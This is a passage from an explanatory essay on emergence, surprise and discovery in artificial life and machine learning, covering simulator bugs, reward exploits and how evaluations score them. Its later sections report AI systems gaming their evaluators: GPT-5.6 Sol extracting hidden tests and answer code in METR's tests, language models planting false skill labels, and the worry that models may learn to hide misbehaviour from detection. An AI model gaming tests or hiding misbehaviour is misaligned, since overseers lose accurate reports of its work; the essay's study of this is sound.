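For a search, it matters more whether the result can be found without running every step. Anyone can find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* without adding them one by one, because it equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Nobody knows a similar formula for the gait that a Walker2d figure will have after a million steps of learning. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2021) uses the term "computational irreducibility" for systems that have to go through all their intermediate states to reach the final one. Designers of such a system can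 know every rule and still be surprised by the result, which fits Turing's later reply to Lovelace.

### Design, observation, surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software, robots and chemistry, often describe surprising behaviour as emergent. Emergence means a pattern in a system's overall behaviour that is not written in the rules for its parts. In 1999 Edmund Ronald, Moshe Sipper and Mathieu Capcarrère complained that their colleagues used the word too freely, sometimes in place of an explanation, and proposed a test for it. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, set out three conditions:

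1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in a language L1.
2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in a language L2.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are different, and the observer finds the causal link between them non-obvious.

One of their cases is Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. At each step, the ant moves forward one square. If the new square is white, the ant paints it black and turns right, and if it is black, the ant paints it white and turns left. The design language L1 contains only single moves, colours and turns. Over tens of thousands of moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction indefinitely. The word "highway" belongs to L2, since it appears in none of the rules. Ronald and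 colleagues know the rules and still find the highway surprising, so the ant passes their test.

A wall-following robot does not pass the test. Its designer gave it two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles. Although neither includes following a wall, anyone who knows about both can easily deduce that the robot will travel alongside one.

They are less sure about simulated birds that flock by avoiding collisions with their neighbours, matching their direction and staying close to them. They think the flocking was clearly emergent when it was first reported in 1987, but one could argue that it no longer passes the test, because the technique has become common in computer graphics. The simulated birds still behave as they did in 1987, so any change in the verdict comes from a change in what observers find surprising.

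Ronald and colleagues recognise that even a novice magician can surprise people, so they ask how long the surprise lasts once the observer tries to connect the description of a system's design with the description of its behaviour. This is a sensible test for emergence, but it does not identify discovery very well. Box surfing surprised the designers of hide-and-seek, but its explanation is short, so the surprise fades quickly. The seekers still found something that nobody had told them about. The two descriptions are much harder to connect for the Avida programs that evolved to perform EQU, because those programs depended on many interacting instructions.

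The test has another limitation for evolved systems. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, point out that people usually write the fitness function in L2. An engineer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles rewards it for avoiding obstacles. The resulting behaviour may be hard to explain in terms of sensors and motors, and so pass the test, even though the engineer requested obstacle avoidance.

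### Surprise that people plan for

Ronald and Sipper use an imaginary cleaning robot to show how an engineer can expect to be surprised. The engineer evolves a robot to pick up litter in an office, and the client is pleased when tests show that it clears 72% of the items. But the engineer cannot fully explain the robot's strange routes around the room.

They use "unsurprising surprise" for cases where the engineer expects the robot to work but doesn't expect to understand how, and compare it to planning your own surprise birthday party. They contrast it with "unsurprise", which classical engineers aim for, as when they lay a painted track for a mail cart, and "surprising surprise", which takes people completely aback.

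A failure can move a system from the middle category to the last. Ronald and Sipper's earlier paper, *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, describes a hypothetical neural network that recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer eventually blames the lighting but cannot explain the failure in terms of the network's connections, just as they could not have explained its earlier success, and can only retrain it on site.

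Whether the cleaning robot's behavior was a surprise depends on how it is described. "The robot clears most of the litter" was expected and specified, while "the robot takes this route" was neither. Anyone who claims a discovery therefore has to say which description the claim is about.

### Emergence without an observer

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defines emergence without referring to the observer's feelings. He considers a system of small parts and a rule that determines how they change. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if a person can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, such as the starting state, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step.

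His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive. A living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and dies otherwise.

Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each cell has three living neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two. The R pentomino has only five cells, but it grows and throws off debris in a way nobody knows how to predict. People had to run it to find out whether it would grow forever, and it settled into a stable state after 1,103 steps. By Bedau's definition, the fact that its growth ends is weakly emergent.

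Bedau means this as a fact about which derivations exist. A being with unlimited calculating speed would finish the 1,103 steps sooner than we do, but it could not skip any. Turing's proof also applies, because people can build a general-purpose computer out of Life patterns, so no method can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down.

Bedau admits he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, but thinks the empirical support is good enough. Much of that support, though, is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one, so the evidence still depends partly on observers. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a similar objection by Wilson (2013), who held that weak emergence can only concern what people are able to know.

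Weak emergence is a stricter version of the test of whether someone could read a result off the specification. It classifies two earlier cases sensibly. The final line of the weasel program is not weakly emergent, because anyone can read it in the code. The structure of the language in Kottur and colleagues' most restricted game is not weakly emergent either, at least for agents with perfect scores, because a short counting argument shows that their language must be compositional.

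But weak emergence covers many things that nobody would call discoveries. Dawkins's first run took 43 generations, and apparently the only way to get that number from the code and the random numbers is to go through the run. Bedau accepts that his definition applies very widely and that most weakly emergent properties are uninteresting. A weakly emergent result may therefore be either a discovery or trivia, though a result that lacks weak emergence was probably within the designers' reach before the run.

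### Putting a number on surprise

Ronald and colleagues mention that researchers could write down their expectations before an experiment. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers on how often they experience surprise, perhaps with physiological measurements to back up their answers. Written forecasts would be easier to collect than physiological measurements and would remove hindsight bias.

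If a forecaster assigns probability *p* to an outcome and it happens, its surprise in bits is −log₂ *p*. The surprise is 1 bit for a forecast of 50%, 3.3 bits for 10%, and 6.6 bits for 1%. Dembski and Marks use the same formula for the difficulty of a search, but here *p* comes from the forecaster's stated beliefs instead of blind sampling.

Suppose somebody had asked the designers of hide-and-seek what seekers would do once hiders had locked the ramps away. The probabilities are invented:

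| Forecast | Probability | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that works | 89% | 0.2 bits |
| Ride on a box | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| Something else | 10% | 3.3 bits |

If a designer had never thought of riding on a box, box surfing would have counted as "something else", with a surprise of only 3.3 bits. An outcome that nobody imagined can therefore score lower than one that somebody imagined and dismissed. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking several people for forecasts and recording separately whether anyone named the outcome.

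A high surprise score can also mean very little, so it is more useful to compare the actual surprise with the average the forecaster expected. If a forecaster thinks that 100 outcomes are equally likely, any of them will have a surprise of 6.6 bits, which is also the expected average. If the forecaster instead gives one outcome a 99% chance and another 1%, the expected average is only 0.08 bits, so the 6.6 bits from the unlikely outcome would be remarkable.

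Gershenson measures emergence by the average itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

E = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log₂ *p*ₙ) / log₂ *n*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities of the *n* possible patterns. E is 0 if the past completely determines what comes next and 1 if the past doesn't help predict it. Fair coin tosses have an E of 1. This makes sense for a measure of new information, but a high E cannot identify a discovery, because random noise also has a high E.

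Forecasters also differ in skill. About one in a hundred of the outcomes that a good forecaster rates at 1% should happen. If one in ten happens, 3.3 bits would be a fairer score than 6.6, and the difference measures the forecaster's overconfidence.

### Cheap surprises and expected discoveries

Someone who knows little about a system will find many of its results surprising, so if a result surprises only newcomers, their surprise reflects their inexperience. Ronald and colleagues quote the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who asked whether surprise at a robot's behaviour comes from inadequate analysis of its parts or from something else. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers develop better intuitions with experience, although even experienced ones sometimes get comical results from a new simulation.

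In *A Turing test for emergence*, Boschetti and Gray compare a program's output to Pythagoras' theorem, which was already implicit in Euclid's axioms. They hold that running a program transforms information without generating any. On this view, all surprise at a closed program comes from our limitations. But they accept that people sometimes cannot foresee the consequences of their own code, so their view is compatible with Turing's reply to Lovelace. Surprise is much better evidence of discovery when experts have seriously tried and failed to predict the result than when a few minutes' thought would have prevented the surprise.

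Conversely, people can fail to be surprised by something new. Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon built Aevol, a model of evolving genomes, to study gene order. According to Lehman and colleagues, that work produced no useful results on gene order. Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that her only clear finding was that the sizes of both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome scaled with the mutation rate, which she assumed was trivial. Duret told her that the finding about the non-coding part was a scoop.

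Biologists already knew Drake's rule, which states that microbes with higher mutation rates have smaller genomes. Theory explained the rule for the coding part of the genome, but no model had predicted it for the non-coding part. Aevol showed the effect there because it included large rearrangements of the genome as well as single-letter mutations, and the finding led to a more general mathematical model. The person who knew the program best saw nothing remarkable in the result, and recognising what was new required wider knowledge of biology.

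People can predict a result and still discover it. Physicists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964 and count its detection in 2012 as a discovery, because the theory had not settled whether the particle existed. Similarly, a designer who lists ten strategies that a search might find, and gives each a 10% chance, still has to run the search to learn which one it will find. If the designer has good reasons to give one detailed description a 99% chance, much less is left to discover.

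### Sudden abilities in language models

Language model researchers also disagree about emergence and surprise. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) quotes their further condition that nobody could have predicted the ability by extrapolating from small models. Performance stays near chance until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance.

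*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples from the 2022 paper. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps might come from how researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that measures such as exact match, which give credit only for a completely correct answer, show sharp jumps, while the probability of individual tokens changes smoothly.

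To see how this can happen, suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *a*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *a*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, an increase of less than a fifth, exact match rises from 0.11 to 0.60. At a per-token accuracy of 0.60, a model would more likely than not get every question wrong on a 100-question test. Researchers would then record a score of zero and might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

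The ability is still real, because someone who needs a ten-digit number needs all ten digits, just as an Avida organism needed all 32 digits of EQU to earn its reward. But the calculation undermines the claim that nobody could have predicted the jump. A researcher who had plotted accuracy per token could have extended that curve and calculated when exact match would rise sharply.

Later work has supported parts of both positions. The 2025 survey lists tasks on which performance jumps even when answers receive partial credit, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often follows a simple power law in the amount of computing used for training, at least in controlled settings. It adds that further training after the main run can produce large differences between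 models that used similar amounts of computing, so comparing a few published models by size can mislead.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in small models too, which suggests that sudden change does not require very large scale. *Scaling Trends* found results consistent with such transitions but tested too narrow a range of models to confirm them.

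*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. This meaning is closer to the question of whether people specified the ability, and has little to do with how suddenly it appears. An ability can appear gradually without anyone having planned it, or suddenly because the training text contained thousands of examples.

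*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. It compared models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that differed only in their random starting values. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needed, that is, which earlier tokens to draw on. The paper cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that models of the same size tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it completely, depending on their starting values. Larger models succeed more often.

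A smooth curve and a jump can therefore both correctly describe the same models. Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a task. Averaged over many training runs, performance rises steadily with size. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, which looks like a sudden new ability, and a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of seeing the reverse. Someone who knew the two rates could forecast the average accurately and still not know whether the next large model would learn the task.

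## Exploits of errors in the simulator

A sudden jump in a score can also come from an error in the software that computes it. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but safely. Lehman and colleagues recount that Feldt expected to wait many generations for a good program, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

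The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bug, so suspicion fell on the physics simulator. The evolved programs were producing forces too large for the computer to store. In some number formats, a value that is too large rolls over to zero. A simulator that stores whole numbers only up to 65,535, for example, would record a force of 65,536 as 0. The score depended on the mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Zero force meant no stress, so braking that could have wrecked a physical aircraft earned a perfect score.

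This was a simulator exploit, like box surfing in hide-and-seek. We can tell a simulator exploit from a reward exploit by asking whether the behaviour would still score well if the software worked exactly as its designers intended. Feldt's programs would not, but the boat in CoastRunners would, because the game's makers meant the targets to reappear.

### Energy from large time steps

Karl Sims ran into a different kind of error when he evolved swimming creatures. A simulator calculates motion in short time steps. Sims first used Euler's method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up when parts moved fast. Lehman and colleagues report that some creatures exploited these errors by quickly twitching small body parts, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

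A weight bouncing on a spring is a simple model of a twitching part. Let *x* be its distance from the resting position, *v* its velocity and ω its frequency in radians per second. Without friction, its acceleration is −ω²*x*, and its energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*². In the physical world that energy would stay constant. With a time step of length *h*, Euler's method calculates

new *x* = *x* + *hv*

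new *v* = *v* − *h*ω²*x*

Putting the new values into the formula for energy gives

(*v* − *h*ω²*x*)² + ω²(*x* + *hv*)² = (1 + ω²*h*²)(*v*² + ω²*x*²)

The two terms containing *xv* cancel when the brackets on the left are multiplied out. Each step therefore multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², wherever the weight is and however fast it is moving. The gain depends on the square of the frequency, so fast motion gains by far the most:

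| ω*h* | Steps per oscillation | Energy gained per step | Energy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 628 | 0.01% | 1.1 times the original |
| 0.05 | 126 | 0.25% | 12 times |
| 0.1 | 63 | 1% | about 21,000 times |

A swimmer also loses energy to the water. If drag adds an acceleration of −*cv*, the energy of an oscillating weight changes by an average factor of 1 − *ch* + (ω*h*)² per step, so it grows only if ω²*h* is greater than *c*. Slow movements lose more energy to drag than they gain from the error, which helps explain why Sims could use the method for ordinary motion without trouble. Small parts gain energy more easily because a lighter weight on the same spring oscillates faster. A weight with a quarter of the mass oscillates twice as fast, and the error increases its energy by four times as large a fraction per step.

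Sims's creatures had joints driven by neural networks, not springs, so this calculation explains the direction of the error but not the speeds they reached. Halving the time step roughly halves the false growth over a given period but doubles the computing. Calculating the new velocity first and using it to update the position takes less computing than that. The spring's energy then fluctuates a little but doesn't build up, provided the steps are short enough.

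Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that adjusted its own time step. To save computing time, it used long steps for robots with few cells and shorter ones for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable. The search arrived at robots with only a few cells, whose time steps were so long that the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

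Simulators often calculate such a push as if the ground were a spring, with a force proportional to depth. A cell that sinks gradually compresses the spring and gets back only the energy it put in. But if a cell moves from above the ground to a depth *d* in a single step, the simulator gives it the energy of a compressed spring, which is proportional to *d*², even though the cell did no work to compress it. At 1 metre per second, a cell can sink up to 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step and up to 10 millimetres in a 10-millisecond step, so the extra energy can be 100 times as great with the longer step.

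Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed how they calculated the time step, and raised the minimum size of a robot. The size limit restricted the robots' bodies without changing the physics.

A simulator that is accurate for nearly everything people try in it can still fail in a search, because candidates that raise their score by triggering an error tend to spread. Fixing one error may only expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to prevent this, but the search then found arrangements that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. A search can also exploit a simulator that is a neural network rather than handwritten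 physics. Something similar can happen in physical hardware, where an evolved circuit once scored well by picking up radio signals from nearby computers.

### Faults in the software around a game

Researchers who train agents in an existing game usually add software that passes actions to the game and decides when to give a reward. The game and the added software can each work properly alone and still work badly together.

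In early StarCraft experiments that rewarded agents only for the outcome of a battle, the reward rose during training, and the researchers assumed that the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the added software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in program then took over their units. It was quite good at fighting, and the wins came from its skill.

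*Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) describes a more elaborate case in NetHack, where the task was to reach the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. The agent received one reward for success and another based on a language model's judgments. To create the second reward, the researchers showed the model pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens.", asked which was the better sign of progress, and trained a program to turn these preferences into a reward.

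The agent almost never went below the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, a hallucinogenic monster, which it killed and ate. Hallucinating in NetHack makes monsters look like other characters. The agent then found another monster and did not attack it, even if the monster attacked first. If that monster came to look like the Oracle before the hallucination ended, the software recorded a success, because it checked only the appearance of the character near the agent.

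*Motif* reports a success rate of about 30%. Dharna and colleagues later gave 40%, but the original paper is the better authority. The rate does not measure how often the agent reached the Oracle. The researchers also tried a version in which success counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent succeeded less often but still did well, so it could learn the intended task when the shortcut no longer counted.

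An agent trained only on the reward for success did not find the trick, probably because it lacked the skills to survive long enough. Rewording the question to the language model, with almost the same meaning, produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. The checking software had the same fault in both cases, so a run without an exploit is weak evidence that the software has no fault.

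Exploits can also prevent an agent from learning the later steps of a task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft. A glitch could make an item appear in the player's inventory without the player having made it. The agent could not use such an item, but the reward program counted it. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having one, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe, which requires the table. The researchers thought this was the main reason it failed to progress. Another version, which had first learned to imitate the opening minutes of human games, did not get stuck this way.

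### One fault, two possible repairs

The StarCraft researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore classify the behaviour as exploiting the environment. They say they would have classified it as exploiting the reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for letting the program take over.

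Classifying an exploit by how it was fixed makes the label depend on something that happens after the behaviour. When hiders ran away in hide-and-seek, the designers both limited the play area and penalised leaving it, so the fix doesn't determine a single label. Classifying by cause is better. The StarCraft software unintentionally let another program do the agents' fighting, so this was a simulator exploit regardless of how the researchers fixed it.

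Classifying an exploit by its cause requires knowing what the designers intended, which can be unclear. Dharna and colleagues treat the NetHack hallucination as a reward exploit. But the designers presumably wanted the software to detect the actual Oracle, so a check that accepts a hallucinated one is an error in the scoring software, which would make this a simulator exploit. If the written task had instead been to stand near a character that looks like the Oracle, the same code would have been correct, and the same behaviour would have been a reward exploit. Software that calculates a reward belongs to both the reward and the simulator, so some cases will always be hard to classify.

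The choice of repair has practical consequences even when the label doesn't matter. Suppose StarCraft agents win 30% of their battles when they fight and 80% when they leave and the built-in program fights for them. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, they average −0.4 by fighting and 0.6 by leaving. A penalty of 0.5 for leaving would be too small, because leaving would still average 0.1. The penalty would have to exceed 1, and to set it, the designers would need to know roughly how good the built-in program is. Changing the boundary works regardless of the win rates. A penalty is still useful when researchers cannot change the game's code.

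### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Programs can sometimes interfere with the software that scores them. GenProg, the system that repaired a sorting program by making it return an empty list, produced early examples. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. Many plainly broken programs began to get perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, and the scoring software gave every program full marks when it found nothing to compare. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

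Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. He paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms passed the test because they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

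Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms adapted by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped them up. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, where slowing down would have left the organisms with fewer offspring.

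Language models can influence an evaluator through words as well as actions. Dharna and colleagues describe a system that used two language models to fill an archive with varied programming puzzles. The first model wrote the puzzles, and the second sorted them by the skills they required. In one experiment that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that falsely listed skills its code required. The second model repeated these descriptions, and the archive filled with simple puzzles labeled as advanced ones. The researchers solved this by hiding the comments from the second model.

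METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before the model's release. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model designed intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

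GenProg found its loopholes by changing code at random. A language model can read instructions and error messages and work out how it will be scored, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Such a model can deliberately try to exploit faults in the scoring software, including ones that random changes would be very unlikely to hit.

How often models do this varies widely. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives results from the startup Gray Swan. In 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the evaluation at a rate of 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so at a rate of 62.8%. These rates apply to scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and METR warns that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

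A low rate of observed misbehaviour can also mean either that a system misbehaves less or that it avoids detection better. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and would worry more if later models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Selection can produce the same result without any reasoning. Ofria's organisms passed his test for a time while the trait he was trying to eliminate continued to spread.

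### When an exploit counts as a discovery

Exploits of simulators seem to count as discoveries, since designers do not specify them on purpose and usually could not have predicted them. In the strongest example, a team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari game Q*bert. One player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game kept awarding points instead of advancing. This player raised the best score by a computer player from about 24,000 to nearly a million. According to Lehman and colleagues, nobody had known about the bug, including the original developers, who had worked on a different version.

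The bug was in code that people had written, but players had not found it in decades of play. Anyone with the same version of the game can check it by repeating the moves. The team's search also rediscovered a known bug that lets a player earn points endlessly by luring an enemy off the platform.

The argument against counting an exploit as a discovery is that it answers a different question from the one the researchers asked. Researchers use Atari games to compare learning methods. A score forty times the previous best would suggest a far better player, but the search had found a fault in one game. Sims wanted to know how simulated bodies could swim, and the twitching creatures showed only that his method of calculation gained energy. Specialists in numerical methods already knew that Euler's method can do this, so the swimmers are a weak discovery whichever question we ask, although nobody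 had predicted the particular bodies.

An exploit can therefore be a discovery about the software without being one about swimming, braking or playing games. Such a discovery is useful to anyone who wants to know about the software. Feldt's experience led him to propose evolution as a way of testing programs, and later researchers recognised his work as an important early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies search methods to developing and testing software.

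To find an overflow like the one in that simulator, a tester could evolve inputs and reward those that produce the largest forces. An input that breaks the simulator would then be the intended result. Rewarding only inputs that cause an overflow would give the search nothing to build on until it found one by chance, as with the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU.

The software that scores a search for faults may itself be faulty. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a project that evolved prompts to find out when a language model would give unsafe answers. A classifier estimated how likely each answer was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that made the classifier rate safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not produce unsafe answers. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to exploit.

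A search tends to avoid faults that lower scores instead of exposing them. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving a controller for a simulated robot arm when a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which swung the whole robot round. The two researchers noticed the fault only because the search took five times as long as before.

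Researchers can also suspect an exploit where there is none. Babak Hodjat's team evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals. Some solutions seemed to have too few rules to work, and the team expected to find a bug in the scoring. But when they tested one on every possible input, it was always right. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Like an exploit, it used a detail of the software that the designers had overlooked, but it did what they had asked, at least in software that evaluates rules in that order.

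### One model, three time horizons

Anyone who reports a model's score has to decide whether an exploit counts as a solution. METR summarises a model's ability with a 50% time horizon, based on how long people take to complete the same tasks. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. It does not measure how long the model can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

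For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of leading models had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 24-fold difference made by the treatment of cheating equals about 18 months of progress.

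For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% (3 out of 7) if METR discards those runs, and 60% if cheating counts as success. The horizon would probably be below 20 hours under the first two methods and above 20 hours under the third.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, which is what most users would want to know. It may underestimate what the model can do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets the score by any means. Finding a fault in an evaluator takes some skill, but METR designed the tasks to measure other skills.

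Discarding the runs is fair only if the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it did not cheat. If it cheats mainly when it cannot find a proper solution, discarding those runs removes likely failures and makes the model look better. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The remaining runs constrained the estimate so little that its upper limit was 11,400 hours, about five and a half years of full-time work.

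METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest would count any run with undetected cheating as a success. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

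*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but METR still has to decide how to count a run in which the model exploits the scoring.

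## Testing a result outside the simulator

People can often tell a genuine solution from one that exploits a flaw in the simulator by checking whether it still works elsewhere. Robert Feldt's evolved braking programs relied on the simulator treating a very large force as zero, so they would have failed at once on a physical aircraft.

Testing a result in a second simulator takes little effort and catches faults peculiar to one program, such as the false energy that Karl Sims's swimmers gained from long time steps. But two simulators can share a simplification. If both model the ground as perfectly hard, a gait may work in both and still fail on grass. A physical trial avoids such simplifications, but it covers only the conditions in which it is run.

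### The reality gap

The reality gap is roboticists' term for the difference between how a solution performs in simulation and how it performs in the physical world. They can rarely avoid this gap by skipping simulation, because physical trials take too long. Jakobi (1997) notes in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* that an evolutionary run typically takes hundreds of thousands of trials. At 30 seconds each, 200,000 trials on a physical robot would take 69 days of continuous running.

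Two years earlier, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, had tested how far careful measurement could reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They used measurements to build a detailed simulation of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles and seek light, with different amounts of random noise in the simulation, then loaded the networks onto the robot. Behaviour on the robot matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

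If a simulated sensor always reads exactly 437 at 3 centimetres from a wall, evolution can produce a controller that turns only at 437. On the robot the reading fluctuates, so the controller turns late or not at all. With too much simulated noise, a controller might instead come to depend on random jolts to get out of corners, and the physical robot would supply too few of them.

### Minimal simulations

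Measuring everything becomes impractical as robots and their surroundings get more complicated, so Jakobi's 1997 paper proposed modelling less. The designer first picks a base set, the few features of the world that the behaviour should depend on. The rest of the simulator, which Jakobi calls implementation aspects, is there only because the program needs it to run.

The designer varies base-set features slightly from trial to trial, enough to cover the error in modelling them, so that successful controllers have to tolerate inaccuracy. The designer also varies implementation aspects, but so much that no controller can rely on them.

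Varying the simulator's friction at random can remove an exploit that depends on one value. In an example with invented numbers, one controller scores 60 in every trial, and a second scores 100 when the simulated floor has one particular amount of friction and 10 otherwise. If the simulator always uses that friction, the second controller wins. If the designer picks the friction at random and that value comes up in a fifth of trials, the second controller averages 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28, and selection favours the first. Each controller still needs several trials, because the second has a one in five chance of scoring 100 in any single trial.

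Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot that hung from a gantry and had to tell a triangle from a square by sight and steer towards the triangle. Controllers that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust on the physical robot, even under very noisy conditions. He also evolved a controller that coordinated another robot's sixteen motors so that it could walk around and avoid obstacles. A conventional simulation of that robot would have been very hard to build, since the physical outcome of sixteen motor movements is rarely predictable.

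A minimal simulation requires more knowledge from the designer than a detailed one. In choosing the base set, the designer decides in advance which facts a solution may use. This is a substantial contribution, but it doesn't specify how to use those facts, much as the rules of Go don't specify its standard corner sequences. If the designer randomises friction, no controller that depends on a precisely judged skid can evolve, even if the skid would have worked on the laboratory floor. The method improves the chance of transfer partly by excluding solutions that depend on randomised features, including some that would have transferred.

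### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted a broader version of the idea, called domain randomisation. They usually vary many settings of a full physics simulator between trials, including masses, friction, motor strength, delays, colours and lighting. If the ranges are wide enough, conditions in the physical world fall within the variation used in training.

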